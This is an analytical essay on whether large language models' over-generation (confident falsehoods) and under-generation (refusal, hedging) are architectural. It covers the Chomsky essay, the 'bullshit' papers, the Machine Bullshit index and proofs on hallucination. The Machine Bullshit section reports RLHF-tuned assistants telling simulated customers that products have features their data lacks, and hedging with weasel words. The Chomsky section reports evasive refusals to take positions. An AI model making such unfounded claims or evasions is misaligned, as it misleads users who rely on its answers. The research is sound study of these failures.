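# Over-generation and Under-generation in Large Language Models, and Whether the Architecture Causes Them

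## What Chomsky and his co-authors claimed, and what "architectural" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It can fail in two opposite ways. It over-generates when it produces output it should have excluded, such as false statements along with true ones, or endorsements of wrong acts along with endorsements of right ones. It under-generates when it declines to answer, hedges, or keeps to a narrow range of output even when a good, definite answer was available.

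Over-generation and under-generation are terms from linguistics. They entered the public argument about AI on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, when the *New York Times* published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). The essay concluded that ChatGPT and similar programs always either over-generate or under-generate, and are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Noam Chomsky is the most influential linguist of the past century, Ian Roberts is also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was then a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. Many people had already noticed that chatbots make things up and dodge questions, but the essay called these defects ineradicable. Whether this is true depends on where in a language model the defects come from, because a model has several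 parts that people choose separately.

### How a language model is made

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

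p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The architecture is the fixed layout of that function. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which "attention" layers let each position in the text use information from earlier positions.

Pretraining sets the model's weights and produces a base model. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true. A false sentence that people often write gets a higher probability than a true one that they seldom write, and truth affects the probabilities only to the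 extent that people write true things more often or more consistently.

A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the model on example conversations, then have people rank alternative answers and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers they rank highly more probable. Where a program can check the result, as with computer code, developers can reward correctness directly. These steps change the weights but not the architecture. So if a base model takes sides on some question and the assistant made from it refuses to, the architecture cannot explain the difference.

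Last comes sampling, the step that picks actual tokens from the probabilities. Suppose a model gives three candidate years for a battle 60%, 30% and 10%, and the 60% year is right. Sampling from those numbers as they stand yields a wrong year four times in ten. Developers can sharpen the odds with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the three years get about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the favourite. The same weights therefore over-generate more or less depending on a number that somebody sets after training is over. (If the favourite is wrong, of course, a low temperature only makes the error more regular.)

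### What the two verbs meant in linguistics

Chomsky set the original standard in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he treated a language L as a set of sentences, and a grammar as a mechanism that should produce every grammatical string of L and no ungrammatical string. If G is the set of strings that the grammar generates, the linguist wants G = L. A grammar over-generates if G contains a string that is not in L, and under-generates if G lacks a sentence that is in L.

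A grammar can both over-generate and under-generate, and most do. In *Spotting Overgeneration Suspects* (2007), Gardent and Kow worked on a hand-written computer grammar of French that turned 140 test meanings into 28,167 sentences. Many were ungrammatical, with errors at least as bad as putting the adjective before the article. They marked 1,389 outputs by hand as good or bad, traced the bad ones to particular rules and made 13 changes, which cut the output by 70%, to 8,434 sentences. When they ran the 140 original sentences through the new grammar, it no longer accepted four of them because one new constraint was too strict, which they easily fixed. This is a small example of balancing creativity and constraint. It also shows that a grammar writer can find and repair the rule behind an error, while the developer of a neural network has no such rule to repair.

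Over-generation and under-generation mean something different once a model assigns probabilities to strings. Osborne (2008), in *a problem about overgeneration*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, pointed out that over-generation had worried people less since they began using probabilities, because they could treat a low probability as a sign of junk. The standard language model gives every possible string a probability above zero, so by the 1957 definition it over-generates without limit. The useful measures are instead how much probability the model gives to bad output and how often bad output reaches a reader.

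Linguists also apply these terms to whole theories of grammar. *The problem of overgeneration*, a page of course notes from Stony Brook University, describes a formalism as over-generating when it can express patterns that are unnatural for human language. It rates under-generation as a much worse fault, though someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose might well rank the two the other way round. The use of the terms for theories matters here because one of the complaints in the 2023 essay is about which languages a system could learn, not which sentences it produces.

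### The argument of the essay

Chomsky and his co-authors argued that an intelligent being must be able to say what is not the case and what could not be the case, and that machine learning is limited to description and prediction. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and a counterfactual, as in "The apple would not have fallen but for gravity."

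Their evidence for this gap is that the programs can learn too much. On Chomsky's theory, humans are born with a "universal grammar" that restricts the languages a child can acquire. The programs, he and his co-authors wrote, learn possible languages and impossible ones (artificial languages whose rules no child could pick up naturally) "with equal facility". Similarly, a machine learning system can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. They argued that because such a system cannot rule out the impossible and relies only on shifting probabilities, its predictions will always be "superficial and dubious". They suggested, without reporting a test, that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can usefully talk to John.

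The flat-earth example could mean that the same learner would come to believe the earth is flat or round depending on its training data. That is surely true, but it is also true of people, some of whom have believed the earth is flat. The example could also mean that a single trained model will assert both, which anyone can check by asking it. Chomsky and his co-authors argued mostly for the first claim, about learning, but their conclusion depends on the second, about output.

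They then argued that an intelligent being also limits its own creativity by moral principles. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put online in 2016, posted racist and misogynistic messages after internet trolls fed it offensive material. According to the article, ChatGPT's makers avoided a repeat by crudely restricting what it could contribute to controversial discussions. Watumull had asked ChatGPT five questions, beginning with whether it would be moral to terraform Mars so that humans could live there. The reply set out what "some argue" on each side and ended by stating that the answer depends on one's perspective. When he asked for ChatGPT's own perspective, the reply was that as an AI it had none. The last question was whether its moral indifference was immoral, and the reply was that responsibility lay with the humans who design, train and use AI. Chomsky and his co-authors compared this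 to the "just following orders" defence.

Chomsky and his co-authors use Tay as an example of over-generation and the Mars conversation as an example of under-generation. They argue that without moral reasoning inside the system, any restriction strong enough to prevent another Tay will also stop the system from saying anything worth hearing. If they are right, changes that reduce one failure should increase the other. A developer could answer this argument by reducing both failures at once, but a model that makes fewer false statements because it answers fewer questions would not be enough.

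The examples support the argument less well than Chomsky and his co-authors supposed. They attribute Tay's trouble to its data and ChatGPT's evasions to its programmers, neither of which is part of the network's design. The noncommittal answer about Mars is also a doubtful case of under-generation, since it is very unclear whether a good, definite answer was available.

The essay also conflates three charges, though evidence for one has little bearing on the others. The factual charge is that the systems produce truths and falsehoods alike. Testing it requires asking questions with known answers and counting both false answers and refusals. Testing the moral charge requires cases where nearly everyone agrees about what is right, to see whether a model endorses the wrong side, and separate cases where thoughtful people disagree. Testing the linguistic charge requires training networks on possible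 and impossible languages and comparing how well they learn each. A system could learn impossible languages as easily as English and still get every historical date right, or struggle to learn them and still invent court cases.

When Chomsky answered critics in April, he focused almost entirely on the linguistic charge. In *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, an interview by email, Chomsky and Mirfakhraie (2023) distinguish two flaws in language models. The "minor" one is that the models scan astronomical amounts of data, while a child learns from very little. The "major" one is that they do just as well with impossible languages, which makes them like a physical theory that lists things that happen and things that cannot happen without distinguishing between them. Chomsky said that, because of these two flaws, the models' "basic design" prevents them in principle from replacing linguistics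 as a way to understand the human language faculty. This claim is much narrower than the one in the newspaper, and it implies nothing about how often a chatbot will state a falsehood.

### The first replies

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He disclosed that he was on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He tried the sentence about John and reported that ChatGPT seemed to read it correctly from context. He answered the complaint that a model could learn false facts from false data with "how could it be otherwise?" His most useful point was that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT refuse to take a stand on Mars. It did this through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works by rewards, because ChatGPT is a consumer product and its customers would complain much more loudly if it did take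 stands. If so, the essay's main example of under-generation reflects a business decision. Aaronson offered no comparison of ChatGPT before and after that training, but one could settle the claim.

Aaronson also quoted Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford, who found it "a little sad" that Chomsky, a profound innovator, was now trying to block new approaches. Manning (2024) explains his disagreement more clearly in his lecture slides, *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*. He grants that language is a system of symbols but denies that whatever processes it must manipulate symbols according to rules. He argues that the brain is more like a neural network. He also disputes the essay's use of Wilhelm von Humboldt, whose phrase about making "infinite use of finite means" Chomsky and his co-authors had quoted against language models. On Manning's reading,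 Humboldt held that mental activity always works on language already given and reshapes it, which sounds somewhat more like what a language model does.

On factual errors, however, Manning came close to agreeing with Chomsky. In Stanford Engineering's May 2023 podcast *The future of computational linguistics*, he called hallucination, the tendency to present plausible falsehoods as fact, "a kind of deep architectural fact" about the models. He said that a model with no information about his host's career would confidently and wrongly guess a doctorate from MIT and a first job at Columbia. He thought engineers would reduce the rate of hallucination but that a real cure needed "more profound architectural advances".

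His reasons do not all concern the architecture, though. One is about the training objective, which is only to predict what is most likely to follow. Another is about the architecture itself, in which information passes only forward, with no loop for reconsidering. He added that ChatGPT and GPT-4, when shown their own text and asked how sure they are of it, can often distinguish what they invented from what is true. If so, the network already contains some of the information it needs, and the problem is how it uses that information while writing.

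The essay's defenders mostly objected that critics were looking at the wrong thing. A commenter on Aaronson's blog named Michael argued that the essay was about capacities, not output. In his view, ChatGPT cannot interpret, learn, speak truthfully or be moral, and only produces text that seems to come from something that can. Aaronson replied that by this standard the models only seem to write working code. Michael did not mention that his defence weakens the essay's claim that models over-generate or under-generate. If a model can lack these capacities and still produce any output at all, their absence does not predict either failure.

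The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a better case in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*. He conceded that the essay was overwritten, leaned on anecdotes and had little contact with the empirical literature. He also noted that ChatGPT's output varies so much from one run to the next that single examples prove little, which counts against both the Mars conversation and Aaronson's one trial of the sentence about John. But he argued that good output does not reveal what produced it, just as a stopped clock is right twice a day without tracking time. The language model Minerva could multiply two-digit numbers but failed at four-digit ones, which Marcus took as a sign that it was matching stored examples and had not learned multiplication. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had asked him whether occasional misunderstanding shows that a system never understands. It doesn't, and to learn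 more, Marcus sensibly proposed examining the pattern of errors and what happens on problems unlike those in training.

Chomsky emailed Marcus soon after the post appeared. He wrote that the flaw is "a matter of principle, irremediable", and that better performance on real languages would only expose it further, because performance on impossible ones would rise too. An experiment in which models learned impossible languages much less well than real ones would count against that position, but no score on a test of facts could.

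### Four readings of "architectural"

Chomsky and his co-authors attributed the problem variously to the programs' "design", to their constitution and to machine learning as such. Manning's "architectural fact" was partly about the training goal. These terms cover at least four different claims.

The *transformer reading* is that the error comes from one particular network design, which has attention layers, performs a fixed number of processing steps per token and writes one token at a time. A mathematician could confirm this reading by proving that avoiding the error requires a computation that some other design can perform but a transformer cannot, whatever its weights. An experimenter could confirm it by training a transformer and another kind of network on the same text, with the same objective, and finding the error only in the transformer. The reading is wrong if changing the training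 of a transformer eliminates the error, or if other designs make the error just as often.

On the *text-fitting reading*, the fault lies in training a network, of any kind, to make a finite body of text probable. This is the natural way to read the essay's remarks about machine learning, although strictly it concerns the objective and the data, not the architecture. A theorem showing that any network with a good fit must make errors at some minimum rate would confirm the claim, and one model that fits the text equally well without the errors would refute it. The theorem might also hold for base models, while post-training, which rewards good answers instead of matching text, removes the errors but makes the fit somewhat worse. In that case, the claim would be true of base models but not of the assistants that people use.

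The *computability reading*, the most sweeping, holds that every system that runs as a computer program must fail in this way, however its makers design or train it. Only a proof could confirm that. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so no theorem can make false statements unavoidable for all programs. A theorem can at most show that no program answers every question correctly. The practical importance of that result would depend on whether anyone asks the questions the program fails on. A limit on all computation would also apply to human beings if the brain's workings are computable, which would undermine the contrast between mind and machine that Chomsky and his co-authors relied on.

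The *lone-network reading* limits the charge to a network working by itself, with no search engine, calculator, proof checker or second model to inspect its output. Its supporters would need to show that connecting the network to outside sources or checks sharply reduces its errors, and that further training of the network alone can't reduce them as far. It is unclear whether the essay's charge is against the network or against ChatGPT, a product to which its maker can attach a search engine. Adding one would be a fair answer to a charge against the product, but not to a charge against the network.

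These four claims can all be true at once, and a limit on all programs would also limit transformers. But each calls for a different remedy. If the transformer is at fault, developers need a different network. If fitting text is at fault, they need a different way of training. If the problem is using a network on its own, they need to add tools and checks. If the limit applies to all computation, the only remedy is to let the system abstain. Aaronson's explanation of the Mars conversation fits none of the four claims. If he was right, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT more opinionated by rewarding different answers.

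## The philosophical argument that language models are indifferent to truth

Chomsky and his co-authors supported their factual charge only briefly, by arguing that a system dealing in probabilities cannot rule anything out. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, made a fuller argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, published in June 2024. The paper soon had more than 400,000 reads, according to Times Higher Education. Its thesis is that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it writes, even when what it writes is true. "Bullshit" is a technical term from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

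### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

In *On Bullshit*, a short book that began as a 1986 essay, Frankfurt (2005) distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to attend to the truth. To lie about how much money is in his pocket, he must think he knows the amount and deliberately say something different. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, whether or not it is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think him a patriot, not to deceive them about American history.

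Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still objectionable because of how it was made. So we cannot tell whether a chatbot bullshits by counting its errors, or predict how many errors it will make from the claim that it bullshits.

Frankfurt also described something close to the two failures in the Chomsky essay. He wrote that someone who stops believing that anyone can tell true statements from false ones can either make no assertions about the facts or go on making assertions that can only be bullshit.

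Frankfurt was less clear about whether a bullshitter must deceive anyone. He wrote that the essence of bullshit is simply a lack of concern with how things are, and gave the example of Fania Pascal, who told Wittgenstein after her tonsil operation that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she did not know how such a dog feels. But Frankfurt also wrote that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents what he is up to, which Pascal hardly did.

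### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

The Glasgow philosophers dealt with this ambiguity by defining two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is any utterance that a speaker produces without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

They start from the fact that the program writes by predicting the next word, and infer that its goal, if it has one, is to produce human-like text. They then reject the terms "lie" and "hallucination" for its errors. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false and to intend the hearer to believe it. A hallucination is a faulty perception, but a language model perceives nothing. The model also produces true and false sentences by the same process, so nothing unusual happens when it makes an error.

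"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design shows that they aim at sounding convincing and not at being accurate. The paper anticipates the objection that a rock does not intend to convey truths either. It replies that a rock does not produce text that looks like assertions, and that nobody designed it to be convincing.

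They are more hesitant about hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers think selection can give a thing a function, and with it something like an intention. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, it is in a sense trying to pass for something it is not. They admit this argument depends on controversial views about the mind. They add that even if the program has no intentions, its makers and users do, such as the student who hands in an essay it wrote.

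Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected little benefit from connecting a model to real sources, though this might cure the errors if they were hallucinations. They argued that the model would use a database as it uses everything else, to make its text more convincing. In the recording *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, Slater puts the basic worry more simply, saying that the model "is not verifying things with the real world".

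### Does predicting text entail indifference?

Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that language models don't care whether their answers are right, because they only predict likely next words. When a model names the capital of Canada, "there's nothing there to do the caring."

But a thermometer has no intentions either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. The no-intentions half of the Glasgow dilemma is therefore not enough by itself to show that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reasonably reply that people make thermometers to track temperature, whereas they made ChatGPT to sound convincing. The argument would then depend on what ChatGPT's makers built it to do, and on whether it does only that.

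Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote that the models' "basic architecture" reveals their aim, but they were describing the pretraining objective, which does not determine what a network comes to represent in order to meet it. Their comparison with selection raises a problem for this argument. Natural selection rewarded only leaving offspring, yet it produced eyes that track where things are, because animals that could see left more offspring. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On that account, if part of a network exists because tracking facts lowered the training penalty, then tracking facts is one of its functions. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on Wright to distinguish several meanings of "function", and concludes that the bullshit charge has implausible implications and is incoherent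 in its broader aims.

A defender of the charge could answer that eyes evolved among real food and real predators, while a model is trained only on text. How much this matters depends on the text. For a sum that nobody has written down, a model can reliably give the right digits a high probability only by working the sum out. (Training does not always achieve this, as Minerva's failure at four-digit multiplication showed.) But if 70% of the passages that complete a certain sentence use a popular myth and 30% use the truth, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking facts to the extent that facts shape what people write, and also for tracking people's mistakes. A network could track both and also represent which is which, but only measurements inside networks can show whether any does.

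The Glasgow philosophers granted part of this. They wrote that true sentences are often likely ones, so a model may be right more often than chance and still be indifferent to truth, like a human bullshitter who mixes in some truth. An example from Landes makes this harder to accept. A friend always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says three hours, you learn that he slept longer, because his lie has a known connection with the truth. If he instead made up a number, you would learn nothing. By that standard, the answers of a model that is right nineteen times out of twenty are not bullshit, because they are good evidence about the world.

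"Indifferent to truth" can mean having no attitude towards the truth, or giving output that does not vary with the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue well that language models are indifferent in the first sense, but a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know whether they are indifferent in the second.

Post-training complicates the argument. When developers reward answers that a program has checked, the network has its weights partly because they led to correct answers, so it is wrong to say that its makers aimed only at convincing text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater discussed OpenAI's plan to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted both that it would completely solve the problem and that the result would still be a large language model. If the result is not a large language model, it is no counterexample to their thesis, but the thesis then covers fewer systems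 and perhaps excludes the chatbots people use.

A better reply is that many of the rewards come from human ratings, and raters can reward only what looks right to them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) develops this idea. It treats bullshit as a way of producing statements, found wherever a process rewards them for seeming convincing and ignores their accuracy. The result is "bullshit without bullshitter". This also answers the objection, in the blog post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, that attributing indifference to something that is not an agent is a category mistake. If indifference belongs to the process, the model needs no attitudes. But the charge then holds only for processes that ignore accuracy, and developers can change what they reward.

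### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference by comparing what a model asserts with what it "believes". For each statement they record two numbers. The belief, p, is the probability the model gives to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first token of the answer. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The Bullshit Index is

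BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, q is the share of statements it asserts, and r is the correlation between its beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that the two are unrelated.

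A model that believes four statements at 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 has a σ of 0.316. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, its average belief is 0.8 for the asserted statements (μ₁) and 0.2 for the denied ones (μ₀), and q is 0.5. Then r = (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5 = 0.95, and the index is 0.05. If it instead asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, both averages are 0.5, so r is zero and the index is 1. If it asserts only the two statements it thinks are false, r is −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. This fits Frankfurt's account, since a liar's statements depend on the truth as much as an honest person's do.

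Liang and colleagues used the index to study post-training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their main test was a simulated shop in which a customer sees three products and their prices and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also has a list of product details. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the requested feature to present, absent or unspecified, which gave 3,600 scenarios. A second language model judged what the assistant told the customer. The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

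| Feature in the assistant's data | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues found that the models' beliefs had changed much less than their claims, so the models had mainly stopped reporting what they believed about the products rather than become confused about them. In one example, two televisions had no panel type listed. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer this, but afterwards it said that both could potentially deliver deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

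This is fairly strong evidence against the architecture causing this particular failure, because the network had the same design before and after. It provides little evidence about pretraining, since the models already answered as polite shop assistants beforehand. The *Machine Bullshit* project page attributes the failure to the timing of human feedback. If people rate a conversation before they know how the purchase turned out, they reward promises. The page proposes simulating the outcome before asking for the rating.

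RLHF also made the shop assistants vaguer. A language model acting as judge found more unverified claims after the training, but also more "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Over-generation and a form of under-generation therefore increased together, whereas the Chomsky essay suggests a trade-off between them. In a separate test of five released models on political opinions, the share of replies with weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. These labels are less reliable than the shop results because human raters barely agreed about them. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although the judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

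### What the index can show about indifference

The index treats a model's output as its "belief", so it measures whether the model's answers to a quiz match its statements to a customer. A low score does not show that the model cares about truth, or even that its answers are true, because a model whose statements match its mistaken beliefs also scores low. A high score can show that a model answers more accurately in one setting than in another. This is a problem for the view that the network contains nothing but convincing text, because the quiz answers must draw on something that the sales talk leaves out.

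The index also rises when a model merely lowers its threshold for asserting a statement. Suppose the model in the four-statement example now asserts everything it believes at 0.3 or above. It asserts three statements, μ₁ is 0.63, μ₀ is 0.1, and the index rises from 0.05 to 0.27, even though the model still believes every statement it asserts more strongly than the one it denies. Some of the rise after RLHF could have this cause, since the models made far more positive claims. The models also did not become wholly indifferent to truth. Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature less often when its data showed that it was absent (68%) than when it was present (98%), whereas a wholly indifferent model would have claimed it equally often in both cases.

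Liang and colleagues report much higher scores for two released models on a different set of scenarios, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores are hard to interpret because every scenario had bad news to disclose. A model that correctly believed the bad news every time would have beliefs that hardly varied, so a correlation would reveal little. The scores also do not match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, for which the formula would give 0.52 and 0.87. The mismatch is probably due to a misplaced decimal point.

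*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for indifference to truth by counting the reasoning tokens models use before answering when told to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter. It hypothesizes that liars use the most tokens and bullshitters the fewest, since a bullshitter doesn't need to represent the truth. A model that bullshits on request may behave quite differently when someone just asks it a question. Still, a reliable gap between truth-tellers and bullshitters would be evidence against the idea that a model does the same thing whichever role it plays.

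### Which premises need evidence

Some of the Glasgow argument does not depend on experiments. Because the pretraining penalty does not measure truth, a low penalty does not show that a particular statement is true. Fluency and confidence are therefore poor evidence that an answer has been checked. If models have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot lie in the traditional sense, although their makers can still mislead people with them.

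The other premises are empirical. They depend on whether a network represents which statements are true, whether that representation affects what it writes, what its post-training rewarded, and whether access to sources makes it more accurate. The answers may differ between two models with the same architecture, as they did in the simulated shop. The argument also doesn't depend on attention layers or any other feature specific to transformers. If it succeeds, it applies to any network trained only to continue text, which puts it under the text-fitting reading of "architectural", but it doesn't establish how often such a network makes errors.

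## Proofs about errors in any model fitted to text

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that any model that is trained only to continue text and fits that text well must err on some kinds of fact at or above a minimum rate. This minimum applies to any architecture, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

### Facts that appear only once

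Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. In their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has not read about this lunch cannot distinguish the sentence from similar false ones. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 less than 120,523, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts of that kind.

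The proof uses an old result about sampling. After someone has caught N butterflies in a forest, statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. Alan Turing estimated it as the fraction of caught butterflies that are the only ones of their species. This works because if one butterfly is removed from the collection at random, its species is missing from the rest exactly when it was the only one of that species. So if 20% of the butterflies are the only ones of their species, the next one has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

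A training text might contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20 million of the statements give birthdays that appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same sources would give birthdays that the training text lacks. A model that imitates those sources well will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. With no clue to the date, it will pick a wrong one 364 times out of 365, so nearly 20% of all the birthdays it states will be false.

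Kalai and Vempala call a model that imitates text this well "calibrated", meaning that all the statements it produces with roughly the same probability are, on average, just as common in real text as in its output. Calibration in this sense depends on how often the model writes something, not on how sure it claims to be. If an assistant says "I don't know" whenever it has not learned someone's birthday, its stated confidence may be perfectly accurate, yet it can still be badly calibrated in this sense because people who write about a birthday usually give the date.

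Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text:

error rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The bound assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. For sentences about lunches, false alternatives outnumber true ones so heavily that the third term is negligible. For birthdays, each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless. A better theorem from 2025 covers the birthday example.

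The theorem does not cover some of the most notorious errors. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases. Published works usually appear in many places, such as an author's web page and other people's reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data, and the theorem does not require a well-fitted model to invent any. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models do so partly because their weights have to store so much else. They add that different architectures or learning algorithms might reduce such errors, so the architecture may be a cause of invented references, though not of invented birthdays.

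### From writing statements to judging them

In May 2025 Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors with a more general argument. A program that writes only valid statements has to avoid all the invalid ones, so writing only valid statements is in a sense at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid. The paper makes this precise by turning any language model into a program that judges validity.

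Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. The training text contains only valid statements, and p(x) is the probability of statement x in text of that kind. The model gives x the probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

To test the model as a judge, draw half the test items from p, so that they are valid, and pick the other half evenly from E. Count the model as calling a statement valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as calling it invalid otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

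err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The remaining symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of statements that the model classifies as valid. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of real text that does.

Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the model's training sample covers only 800 of them. The model gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each date for those 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. Used as a judge, the model rejects all the errors, but also the 200 true statements missing from its sample. Those are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The 800 birthdays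 in the sample make up 80% of real text and 80% of the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.20 − 0.003, or 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

The proof deals separately with false statements that the judge accepts and true ones that it rejects. Each false statement above the threshold counts for 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. A calibrated model writes statements below the threshold as often, in total, as they occur in real text. But it gives each one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, and the rest of its below-threshold output is false.

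Pretraining tends to make δ small. Its penalty, as the first section explained, is −log p̂ averaged over text. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all the statements in T by a number s, and then rescale all its probabilities to add up to one, the average penalty changes at the rate p̂(T) − p(T) at s = 1. This rate is δ apart from its sign. A slightly smaller s therefore lowers the penalty if the model writes statements in T too often, and a slightly larger s lowers it if the model writes them too seldom. As long as δ is not zero, one of these simple adjustments improves the fit, and training a flexible network to lower the penalty should eventually produce it.

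A model can avoid this minimum error rate only by fitting the text badly. A model that outputs only the 800 known birthdays makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2, which reduces the minimum to zero. It also assigns zero probability to true statements outside its data, a loss of breadth that the next section covers. A model that always writes "I don't know" also makes no errors, but it fits the text even worse.

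Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text does not help as much as one might hope. The 2025 theorem counts them as valid and allows any number of them. But a model that abstained on every birthday it had not seen would abstain more often than the text does, and δ would rise. For birthdays, with N statements of which a share sr are one-offs, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

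err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million statements, 20% of them one-offs, and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18%. The usual summary, that the model errs on at least 20%, leaves out the correction terms. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate in the same case is at most 20.1%, so a better proof could not raise the minimum much.

The theorem assumes that questions come in the same mix as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails, but they do not prove that. People who ask mostly about celebrities should see fewer errors than the bound suggests, because celebrities' birthdays usually appear more than once in the training text. An expanded version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026),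 cites an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between errors, one-off facts and calibration.

### What the bound implies about the architecture

The proof uses no property of transformers and does not depend on next-word prediction. Any set of probabilities over whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, a model's writing word by word matters no more than a person's speaking word by word. For arbitrary facts, their theorem therefore supports the text-fitting reading of "architectural" but not the transformer reading. Replacing the transformer with any other network that fits the text equally well would not change the minimum error rate.

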